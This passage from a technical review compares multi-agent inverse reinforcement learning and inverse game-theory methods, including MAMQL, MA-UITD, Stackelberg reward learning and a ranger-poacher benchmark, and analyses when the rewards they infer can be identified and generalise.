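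Haynam and colleagues also report that the mean squared error of MAMQL's rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. This measure is hard to interpret here. The demonstrators in *Overcooked* delivered about 1.2 soups in 50 steps, so the true reward was nearly always zero. A method that predicts small rewards everywhere, which MAMQL's squared term encourages, gets a small error even if it rewards the wrong actions.

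### Learning from a fixed record

MA-AIRL must run its policies in the game as it learns. MAMQL can in principle learn from recorded trajectories alone, but it did better with new ones, which Haynam and colleagues used in their experiments. Researchers studying animals have only recordings, because nobody can build a faithful simulator of a pair of mice. MAMQL also requires a short list of possible actions, but a mouse's direction and speed vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD for this situation.

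One method represents agent $i$'s reward as $\phi(s')\cdot w_i$, where $\phi(s')$ is a list of features of the state in which the agents arrive. A network learns the features, which all agents share, while each agent has its own weights $w_i$. The successor features of an action are the discounted totals of these features that the agent expects after taking it. Suppose that running left would give a mouse a total of 4 for being in a certain zone and 1 for being near its partner, while running right would give totals of 1 and 3. With these same successor features, a mouse that puts all its weight on the zone prefers left, while one that puts all its weight on being near its partner prefers right.

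What a mouse can expect also depends on what its partner does. Let $\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)$ be agent $i$'s belief about the others' actions. Its belief-conditioned successor features satisfy

$$\psi_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s')+\gamma\,\psi_i(s',a_i')\big],$$

where the average runs over the others' actions according to $\mu_i$, the next state and the agent's own next action. The value of an action is $\psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i$, and the agent chooses by the logit formula.

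Letting reward depend only on the state the agent arrives in is a strong restriction, and it removes most of the ambiguity from potential shaping. Shaping subtracts an amount that depends on the state the agent is leaving, which such a reward can't represent. In general, the only remaining ambiguity from shaping is a constant added to the reward. Zhang and colleagues chose the restriction because they want to know how animals value outcomes. It would be a poor choice for an agent that dislikes the effort of moving, unless the state also recorded that effort.

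Training alternates between two losses. The contrastive loss makes recorded actions look better than alternatives $b_1,\dots,b_K$. At precision 1 it is the average of

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i\big)}{\exp\big(\psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i\big)+\sum_k\exp\big(\psi_i(s,b_k)\cdot w_i\big)} .$$

When there are only a few possible actions, the method can compare the recorded action with all the others, which gives the ordinary likelihood, but when actions are continuous it has to sample alternatives. Zhang and colleagues sample them from the same agent's actions at other recorded moments, which introduces a bias that the loss doesn't correct. The scores then measure how much more common an action is in this state than in the whole record. If a mouse turned left 60% of the time in every state, the method would find no preference for left.

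The temporal-difference loss makes the successor features consistent over time. It is the average of

$$\big\lVert\psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})-\phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma\,\psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})\big\rVert^2 .$$

Every quantity here comes from two consecutive recorded steps. The recorded next state already reflects what the partner did and how the environment responded, so averaging over many steps removes the need to model either. Features that are always zero would also minimise this loss, but they would make all actions equally good and so do poorly on the contrastive loss.

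### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning as beliefs

Zhang and colleagues observe that this framework covers both quantal response equilibrium and quantal level-k reasoning. Both use the same formulas for rewards, values and choices. They differ only in the belief, which is $\mu_i=\pi_{-i}$ at a quantal response equilibrium and $\mu_i^{(k)}=\pi_{-i}^{(k-1)}$ for a level-$k$ agent.

This explains why, in the earlier example, four assumptions about a hunter who plays Stag 73% of the time led to four different payoffs for Stag-Stag. If the hunter believes that its partner plays Stag with probability $q$, the log-ratio gives a payoff of

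$$\frac{2-q}{q}.$$

The two versions of level 1 have beliefs of 1 and 0.5, which give payoffs of 1 and 3. A level-2 hunter has a belief of 0.64, which gives a payoff of 2.13. At a quantal response equilibrium, the belief equals the hunter's own frequency, 0.73, which gives a payoff of 1.74. An observer who can measure the belief therefore doesn't need to decide between equilibrium and levels.

As tested, MA-UITD sets each agent's belief about the others to their recorded behaviour, so it assumes that agents predict each other correctly, as in a quantal response equilibrium. In a level-k version, the observer would have to simulate the partner that the agent imagined, because the real partner's recorded actions are not samples of that imagined behaviour. The simulation requires a guess at the partner's reward and usually a model of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues leave the joint inference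 of beliefs and rewards to future work. MIRL-ToM does reconstruct changing beliefs, but from a list of profiles that the observer supplies.

### Simulated tests and foraging mice

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated tasks with discrete actions. In Simple Spread, two agents have to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep an agent from its landmark. Their version of Gems ends as soon as the agents collect a purple gem together. Each cell gives the return of the learned policy, followed by the Pearson correlation between the inferred and true rewards on new episodes:

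| Task | Demonstrators' return | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1; 0.64 | −28.1; −0.14 | −21.8; 0.94 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04; 0.18 | 0.47; 0.08 | 0.59; 0.56 |
| Simple Push, other agent | −7.23 | −7.89; 0.58 | −7.44; 0.00 | −7.32; 0.85 |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52; 0.23 | 2.59; 0.14 | 2.95; 0.71 |

MA-UITD did best in every row. Part of its lead in the rewards probably comes from the restriction to states of arrival, which suits tasks where reward depends on positions. In Simple Spread, the network for the reward features received only distances between agents and landmarks. Zhang and colleagues gave the other methods the same information, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the correlation of 0.94 partly reflects the researchers' prior knowledge of the task.

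The data for Gems mixed equal numbers of fully cooperative and fully competitive episodes. MA-AIRL learned only to compete and never collected a purple gem, while the other two methods collected purple gems about half the time, as the demonstrators did. Mixing the episodes conflicts with the assumption of a single joint policy. An agent in a cooperative episode had good reason to expect a cooperative partner, but the method assigns it the average belief across both kinds of episode.

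With continuous actions, there were no baselines for comparison. The correlations were 0.83 in Simple Spread, about 0.65 in Gems, and 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push. That adversary earned −2.29, while the demonstrators' adversary earned −0.06.

The mouse study used continuous movements too. Each mouse's reward was the sum of separate terms for its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The difference between leaders and followers described at the start was statistically significant at one short distance, where followers valued closeness more than leaders did (p = 0.026).

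There are at least two reasons to be careful with this result. When the mice run together, their positions nearly coincide, so it is hard to tell from the record whether a mouse values its own location or its partner's. The mice were also rewarded only if both were in the same zone. A sum of separate parts can't represent a reward that requires two things at once, so a mouse that wanted only that reward would still seem to value the place, its partner or both. How the estimate divides value between the two could then depend on which of them the mouse's movements affected more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that estimates for states the animals rarely visited depend more on the network and its regularisation than on the data.

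### Robots and continuous control

Engineers working on robots and cars usually have a good model of the dynamics, so they can handle continuous actions differently. They call the problem an inverse dynamic game and use costs, which agents minimise, instead of rewards. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers cooperative players and two kinds of Nash equilibrium, one where players commit to a plan at the start and another where they react to the state as it changes.

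*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) studies noisy players who react to the state. Its entropic cost equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium with precision 1 and continuous actions. The logit formula contains an integral over all actions, which is easy to calculate if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. An agent's actions then follow a normal distribution, whose spread reveals how much mistakes add to the agent's cost. For example, the standard deviation of a driver's acceleration is 0.5 if missing the best value by $x$ adds $2x^2$ to the cost, and 0.25 if it adds $8x^2$.

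For other games, the method repeatedly approximates the dynamics and costs around the current trajectory. It then fits the weights of known features as in the single-agent maximum-entropy method, solving the game again after each adjustment. On recorded traffic from several countries, the method predicted drivers' behaviour better than one that ignored their interactions, and almost as well as the intelligent driver model, which experts designed by hand for cars following each other.

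The inverse problem can be easier in games with linear dynamics. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) finds the costs with quadratic programmes, even when the agents face constraints, and includes tests on real robots. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) allows the costs to change over time and bounds the error from estimating them with a finite number of trajectories. Other methods estimate costs during the interaction. For example, *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes how Le Cleac'h and colleagues use a Kalman filter to update their estimates of other agents' costs with each new observation.

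Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, infer only the part of the cost that concerns other agents. They first train a policy $\bar\pi_i$ that imitates each agent as if it were alone. They then assume that each agent minimises

$$\sum_{k\ne i}\mathbb E_{\pi_i,\pi_k}\big[\ell\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\bar\pi_i\big),$$

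where $\ell$ is an unknown cost of interaction, such as coming too close, and the last term measures how far the agent departs from what it would do alone. A neural network represents $\ell$, and training adjusts it until the Nash equilibrium of this game fits the record. In a simulation with five agents crossing each other's paths, 50 demonstrations were enough for a robot to keep about as much distance from the others as the simulated demonstrators did. The interaction cost is the same for everyone, and the agents' individual goals remain hidden in $\bar\pi_i$. Because the demonstrators were avoiding each other all along, $\bar\pi_i$ also absorbs some of the avoidance that $\ell$ is supposed to explain.

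A robot can also take part in the game whose rewards it is learning. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, give the example of a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze and must work out where the person wants to go. The robot infers the person's reward from their joint trajectories, changes its own policy to earn more reward, and then observes how the person responds. Earlier work of this kind assumed that the two agents had identical or opposite rewards, while Mao and colleagues allow any combination. Each new robot policy also reveals a different average of the person's reward, which a fixed set of recorded trajectories can't provide.

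The main requirements of the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Data | Dynamics | Actions | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | Record and new trajectories | Unknown, with a simulator | Discrete or continuous | Noisy responses in turn |
| Wang and Klabjan | Record and simulated play | Known | Discrete | Close to a zero-sum Nash equilibrium in performance |
| MAMQL | Record, and new trajectories in the tests | Unknown, with a simulator in the tests | Discrete | Noisy responses to the others' policies |
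| MA-UITD | Record only | Unknown | Discrete or continuous | Noisy responses to a belief, set to the others' recorded behaviour |
| Mehr and colleagues | Record | Known | Continuous | Quantal response equilibrium |

### What returns and correlations measure

A learned policy can do well even if the inferred reward is wrong. In Simple Push, the reward MAMQL inferred for the agent trying to reach the landmark had no correlation with the true reward, but MAMQL's policy earned more than MA-AIRL's, whose inferred reward had a correlation of 0.58. This can happen because MAMQL derives its policy directly from the action values, without using its joint reward network. Returns are also an imperfect measure of imitation. In Gems with continuous actions, MA-UITD's agents earned 3.98 on average and the demonstrators 3.34. Zhang and colleagues describe this as matching the demonstrators, but a faithful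 copy would have earned the same return.

Pearson correlation is unaffected by added constants and positive scaling, as it should be, but potential shaping can change it. In the example with states X and Y, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.83 across the four combinations of state and action. A low score can therefore mean that a method has found a shaped version of the right reward. This may explain some of MAMQL's poor scores, because its rewards can depend on actions, but it can't explain poor scores for a method like MA-UITD, whose rewards allow almost no shaping.

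High correlations can also mislead, because researchers calculate them on trajectories from the same demonstrators. The penalty of 40 for leaving Y never appears in such data, so a reward that was wrong only about this penalty would still have a correlation of 1. The same problem occurs in games where players make strategic errors. When the hunters had precisions of 0.5 and 1, one wrong payoff table explained their choices perfectly while making Stag better than Hare whatever the partner did. Hunter 1's payoffs in that table have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones when each outcome is weighted by how often it occurs. The tables differ mainly in the payoff for Hare-Hare. That outcome makes up 2% of the record, but hunter 1 would need to know its payoff if its partner switched to Hare.

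## Whether an inferred reward holds when other agents change

Suppose a leader and a follower each choose Left or Right, and the follower knows the leader's policy but not its action. An observer sees the follower only when the leader mixes 50-50. One possible follower gets a reward of 1 for matching the leader and 0 otherwise. Left and Right are each worth 0.5 to it, so it plays each half the time. A second possible follower, which gets no reward for anything, also plays each half the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart however long it watches. If the leader then commits to Left, the first follower plays Left 88% of the time at precision 2, while the second still plays it 50% of the time.

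The two followers look alike because the record contains only an average of the follower's rewards, as under quantal response equilibrium. Let $x$ be what the follower gains by playing Left instead of Right when the leader plays Left, and $y$ what it gains when the leader plays Right. For the follower who wants to match, $x=1$ and $y=-1$. If the leader plays Left with probability $q$, the observer can learn $qx+(1-q)y$, which is zero for both followers at $q=0.5$. If the leader commits to Left, the observer learns that $x=1$, and the earlier record then gives $y=-1$. A 60-40 leader would also work in principle, but the follower would play Left only 60% of the time, compared with 88% when the leader commits to Left. Telling 60% from 50% takes roughly 15 times as many observations as telling 88% from 50%.

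### When a reward is good enough to act on

Games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds are called Stackelberg games. Bergerault and colleagues use them in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* to ask what an inferred reward has to get right. The leader knows its own reward $R_1$ and has an estimate $\hat R_2$ of the follower's reward $R_2$. Let $J(\pi_1;R_2)$ be the leader's expected reward when it commits to $\pi_1$ and the follower responds by the logit formula. If $\hat\pi_1$ is the best policy according to $\hat R_2$, its Stackelberg suboptimality is

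$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_1)=\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1;R_2)-J(\hat\pi_1;R_2).$$

The leader's suboptimality is what it loses by acting on the estimate instead of the true reward. Unlike the Nash gap, it accounts for the follower's reaction to each policy the leader considers. Suppose the leader gets a reward of 1 whenever the follower plays Left. If the follower's policy were fixed, the leader could never gain by deviating, because its own actions wouldn't affect its reward. But if the follower wants to match the leader's action, the leader earns 0.88 by committing to Left and 0.12 by committing to Right, so the suboptimality of Right is 0.76.

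An estimated reward can be far from the true one and still have a suboptimality of zero. In one of the paper's test games, the leader has many actions, but only the first affects the follower, who then gets $\omega$ for one of its two responses. The leader earns 1 if it takes its first action and gets that response, and 0.75 for certain from any other action. At precision 2, committing to the first action is better once $\omega$ is above about 0.55. The true value is 1, so estimates of 0.6 and 5 both lead to the optimal policy. Bergerault and colleagues call this weaker aim strategic identifiability, meaning that the data only have to determine enough of the reward for the leader to choose well.

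Even this can be impossible when the leader's policy is fixed. The proof compares two followers, much like one who wants to match the leader's action and one who wants to mismatch it. Both play Left and Right equally often against a 50-50 leader, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them. A leader who wants the follower to play Left should commit to Left in the first case and to Right in the second. Whichever policy the leader commits to, its losses in the two cases add up to 0.76, so it loses at least 0.38 in one of them, even with infinite data. Bergerault and colleagues construct such a pair for every fixed policy. For example, if the leader always plays Left, both followers are indifferent between their actions against Left and differ only in how they would respond to Right.

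The lemma shows only that this can happen. Its proof allows a separate reward for every combination of actions. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of a few known features and the rank condition holds, a single leader policy can be enough.

### What a follower's mistakes reveal

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* gives an example of why it helps the leader if the follower makes mistakes. The leader's payoff comes first:

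| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays B. The leader then learns only that B is at least as good as A for the follower, and does best by playing Bottom. But experiments with people have produced precision estimates between about 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At 7.6, one of the published estimates, the follower plays A about 32% of the time. The leader then loses about 31 per round on average by playing Bottom and earns about 32 by playing Top. From the 32%, the leader can also infer that A is only 0.1 worse than B for the follower.

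With $m$ leader actions and $n$ follower actions, the follower has $mn$ payoffs. Adding a constant to all the follower's payoffs against one leader action doesn't change its choices, so only $m(n-1)$ differences matter. Each leader policy yields $n-1$ log-ratios, so $m$ policies are enough if none is a weighted combination of the others. The simplest way to meet this condition is to commit to each action in turn. The leader can then use the differences to predict the follower's response to any policy, including ones it has never tried.

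A perfectly rational follower only shows which action is best against each policy, so the leader has to search for the policies at which the follower switches. In the worst case, earlier algorithms for this need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game. When the follower makes mistakes and the leader sees only its actions, the number of rounds needed is on the order of

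$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ the probability of failure, and $\rho$ a number that depends on the follower's rationality and is typically about $1/n$. With five actions each, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 15,000 rounds, leaving out the constant. The leader needs to know the precision, and the advantage fades as the follower approaches perfect rationality, because its mistakes become too rare to measure.

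### Choosing the next policy

A leader who has to try several policies might as well choose informative ones. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who does this while playing. The actions are continuous, and the follower's cost has a known form with unknown parameters $\theta$. After each round, the leader estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then takes the action with the most Fisher information at that estimate. Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on $\theta$. With several parameters it is a matrix, and the leader can score each action by the matrix's trace, determinant or smallest eigenvalue.

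Maximising the trace does not always minimise the total variance of the estimates, although Chen and colleagues state that it does. An action that gives 10 units of information about one parameter and none about another has a larger trace than one that gives 4 units about each, but it leaves the second parameter unknown.

They prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters, but don't bound the error after a given number of rounds. The proof assumes that every leader action distinguishes the true parameters from all others. This rules out situations like the opening example, where two followers respond identically to one leader policy. Under the assumption, a leader who never changed its action would also learn $\theta$ eventually, so choosing actions well reduces the data needed but doesn't make anything identifiable that wasn't already.

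In a second version of the method, the leader minimises its own expected cost minus a bonus for information, and the bonus shrinks to zero over time. Chen and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs, the leader's action converges to the one it would choose if it knew the follower's cost. In their simulations, the action converged faster with the bonus than without it.

The algorithm in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* doesn't require every policy to be informative. It assumes that the follower's reward is $\phi(a_1,a_2)\cdot w$, with $d$ known features and unknown weights $w$, and that the precision $\eta$ is known. Let $\psi_{\pi_1}(a_2)$ be the features of the follower's action $a_2$, averaged over the leader's policy. One response to $\pi_1$ then provides the information

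$$I_{\pi_1}(w)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\psi_{\pi_1}(a_2)\big],$$

where the covariance is over the follower's choice of $a_2$. A policy is informative if the follower chooses among actions that differ in their average features.

The algorithm starts with a warm-up, in which the leader commits to single actions in proportions worked out in advance. These cover every combination of weights that could affect the follower's behaviour. The leader then repeats the same few steps for $K$ rounds. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from all the responses so far, adds up the information from those responses in a matrix $G$, and plays the policy that maximises

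$$\mathrm{trace}\big(G^{-1}I_{\pi_1}(\hat w)\big).$$

After the last round, it computes the best policy for the final estimate.

The inverse of $G$ gives more weight to information that the leader still lacks. In the opening example, with $x$ and $y$ as the weights, suppose the leader has played 50-50 for 100 rounds and estimates that the follower is indifferent. $G$ then has no inverse, because the data contain no information about $x-y$, so the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. If that multiple is 1, another 50-50 round scores 0.01 and committing to Left scores 0.51. Chen and colleagues' scores don't account for what the leader has already learned. In this game, the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue would be zero for every policy, because the responses to any one policy depend on only one combination of $x$ and $y$.

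Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the Stackelberg suboptimality is at most on the order of $d/\sqrt K$ times the leader's largest reward, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the precision and the size of the weights. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{d/K}/44$ times that reward in the worst case. Their proof uses a game in which the leader has $d$ actions, one of which makes the follower slightly more likely to respond as the leader wants. In $K$ rounds the leader can try each action only about $K/d$ times, so it can't reliably detect an effect much smaller than $\sqrt{d/K}$.

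Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as many rounds halve them. The paper also gives an average loss on the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$, which would match the lower bound in $d$ as well. But the usual way of turning a high-probability bound into an average would give $d/\sqrt K$ here, so the proof seems to establish the match only in $K$.

### Rangers and poachers

The main experiment simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark game based on recorded elephant movements. The rangers move first, choosing how often to use each of 23 patrol routes, and the poachers then choose one of 23 locations. A location is worth more to the poachers if it has more animals, and full patrol coverage reduces its value by two-thirds. The algorithm is given the three features (coverage, value and their product) but not their weights. During training, the rangers' reward is the exact opposite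 of the poachers'.

Two baselines use random patrol policies, either one policy throughout or a new one each round. The other three learn from experts who have already solved the game, which gives them an advantage. One uses maximum likelihood to fit the weights to poachers' responses to the optimal patrol policy. The other two apply least squares to behavior at a quantal response equilibrium, and one of these also uses the rangers' actions, as in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*.

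With up to 1,600 observed poacher actions and 50 repetitions, the active algorithm matched or beat all the baselines at the original task, though its lead over maximum likelihood with expert data was small. The lead was clearer when the rangers took on ten new sets of priorities and planned with the rewards they had already inferred. The new priorities called for different patrols, so the rangers had to predict how poachers would respond to policies unlike the original one.

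This experiment doesn't demonstrate the problem in the lemma, because each patrol policy gives 22 log-ratios for three unknown weights, so one policy would normally be enough to determine the weights if the rangers had unlimited data. The active algorithm does better because it learns more from a limited number of observations. Expert patrols may be especially uninformative, because a good patrol makes the locations more equally attractive to the poachers, much as good play in the earlier penalty kick example left the goalkeeper without a preference. The game in which only the leader's first action matters is a better test of active choice, because random policies seldom use that action when there are many others. The active algorithm's lead in that game grew with the number of actions.

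The theory doesn't explain how so little data gave good results. It requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the precision times the size of the weights. For the poaching game, the formula gives roughly 300,000 rounds at 95% confidence, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The experiments used either 50 warm-up rounds or none, and the results differed little.

The simulated poachers also fit the model exactly. They know the rangers' policy, respond with a known precision, and treat each round as if it were the last. Real poachers who realised the rangers were learning might avoid a valuable location for a while to draw patrols away from it.

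The method covers only normal-form games, where each player acts once per round and nothing carries over. In a Markov game, the leader's policy affects both which states the follower reaches and what it earns there, and the follower plans ahead. Bergerault and colleagues leave open how a leader should explore the states of such a game and estimate rewards from trajectories, except when the follower cares only about the present step.

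### Why reproducing behaviour is not enough

In Markov games, researchers often judge an inferred reward by whether optimising it reproduces the recorded behaviour. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can fail completely once agents are free to deviate. In the paper, a mediator, such as a navigation app, learns from an expert how to recommend actions to a group. Besides the value gap, the paper uses a regret gap, which measures how much more an agent could gain by ignoring the learned recommendations than by ignoring the expert's.

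A simplified version of the counterexample has two drivers on a main road for $H$ steps. Driver 1 could turn onto a side road and get a reward of 1 per step there, unless driver 2 blocks it. Driver 2 loses no reward by blocking. Under the expert policy, driver 2 would block, so driver 1 never turns off and the side road never appears in the data. A learned policy can match the expert perfectly on the main road and still have driver 2 let driver 1 through on the side road. The value gap between the two policies is zero whatever the rewards are, but under the learned policy driver 1 can gain almost $H$ by turning off.

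The missing state makes inferring rewards just as difficult. The record contains no choice by driver 2 on the side road, so an observer can't tell whether driver 2 would rather block or stand aside. Even driver 1's reward is unclear. An observer who assumes an equilibrium can conclude that driver 1 wouldn't gain by turning off, but this could be because driver 1 doesn't care for the side road or because driver 2 would block it. If driver 2 were replaced by a driver who stands aside, driver 1 would turn off only under the second explanation.

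Tang and colleagues also examine joint inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts a reward until the learned behaviour earns the same total reward as the expert's. With one agent, its error bound grows with $H$, compared with $H^2$ for copying actions. This advantage disappears for the regret gap, where the bound for both methods is on the order of $\varepsilon uH/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the imitation error, $u$ limits how much a one-step deviation can matter, and both methods need the expert to visit every state with probability at least $\beta$. With $H=100$, $u=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$, this expression equals 1,000, but an agent whose rewards lie between −1 and 1 can gain at most 200.

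Tang and colleagues remove the factor $1/\beta$ in two ways. One gives more weight to recorded states that an agent could reach by deviating, and the other asks the expert what it would recommend there. The same example then gives a bound on the order of 1. They haven't implemented either method.

Bergerault and colleagues, in *Matching Multiple Experts*, work out when imitation keeps the Nash gap small. If the demonstrators visit every state and the learner matches how often they take each joint action in each state, it has recovered their policy and the gap is zero. Matching only how often they visit each state isn't enough. In the paper's three-state example, where rewards depend on actions, two agents who always choose the same action earn 2/3 per step. If they always choose different actions, they visit the states equally often, but the second agent earns −1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$,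 the Nash gap is then at least 16.7 out of a possible 20.

When the match is only approximate, they bound the gap by

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\varepsilon$ the average error in their policies, and $\delta(\varepsilon)$ the most that an agent's best response can change when the others' policies change by $\varepsilon$. If every agent has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, $\delta$ is zero. The demonstrators can then leave states unvisited without harm, because turning off the main road would never pay. In the example with the side road, driver 1's best response depends entirely on what driver 2 would do there, so $\delta$ is large even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

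The bound can be too pessimistic. If both hunters in the stag hunt play Stag a quarter of the time, the slightest change in one hunter's policy completely changes the other's best response, so $\delta$ is large. But payoffs in a one-shot game vary gradually with the policies, so a small error still gives a small Nash gap.

Dominance would also make inferred rewards more reliable, since an agent with a dominant strategy makes the same choices against any opponent. But an observer can't establish dominance by watching the agent against one opponent, as the stag hunt showed.

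### Different opponents, interventions and assumptions

The least intrusive remedy is to find records of the same agent with different opponents. Fu and colleagues suggested this for rewards that should hold against any opponent, and Villin and Dimitrakakis used it to separate altruism from self-interest. But the opponents must differ enough, and whatever made them differ must not have affected the agent in other ways. If rangers patrol the north of a park in the dry season and the south in the rainy season, poachers may be responding to the elephants' seasonal movements as well as to the rangers.

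An observer who chooses the policies can avoid this by varying them independently of the season, and can also choose the policies that would reveal the most. But exploration can do harm, because an informative patrol may leave animals unprotected. It also requires the observer to have a role in the game, which someone watching mice or reading old traffic data does not have. In a Markov game, the observer may also have to bring about situations that the agents normally avoid.

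Assumptions about the structure of the payoffs need no new data. Without features to describe them, the poachers' payoffs in the Lobéké game would have $23\times22=506$ relevant differences, and the rangers would need 23 patrol policies to learn them all. One policy can be enough if the payoffs depend on three known features.

Features can also carry information from visited states to unvisited ones. A result by Freihaut and colleagues uses the ratio of how often a deviating agent would reach each state to how often the demonstrators do. Any method that learns only from recordings needs more data as the largest such ratio grows, and the ratio is infinite if a deviation leads to a state the demonstrators never visited. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result by using a ratio based on features instead, which stays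 finite if the new state resembles a combination of familiar ones. For example, a driver's behaviour at gaps of 20 and 30 metres helps predict their behaviour at a gap of 25 metres on another road.

Constant features, which make all states look alike, give the smallest possible ratio but can't represent most games. If the demonstrators can answer questions about any state the learner reaches, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the ratio. A version with neural networks clearly did better than copying in tic-tac-toe and Connect 4.

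The features in this theory help an inferred reward generalize to new states more than to new opponents. Viano and colleagues assume that each agent's reward and transitions are weighted sums of features after averaging over the other agents' demonstrated policies. If those policies change, so do the averages, and the weights may no longer be right. Predicting how an agent responds to new opponents requires features that describe its reward for joint actions, as in the poaching game.

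Even the right features don't always help, for the same reason as in the penalty kick example. In the opening example, an observer who knows that the follower gets $\theta$ for matching and 0 otherwise still learns nothing about $\theta$ from a 50-50 leader. Against a 60-40 leader, that observer could find $\theta$ from that one policy, while an observer without this knowledge would need two. An observer who wrongly assumed that the follower's reward depends only on its own action would conclude from play against the 50-50 leader that the follower is indifferent between its actions, and would discover the error only when the leader changed its policy.
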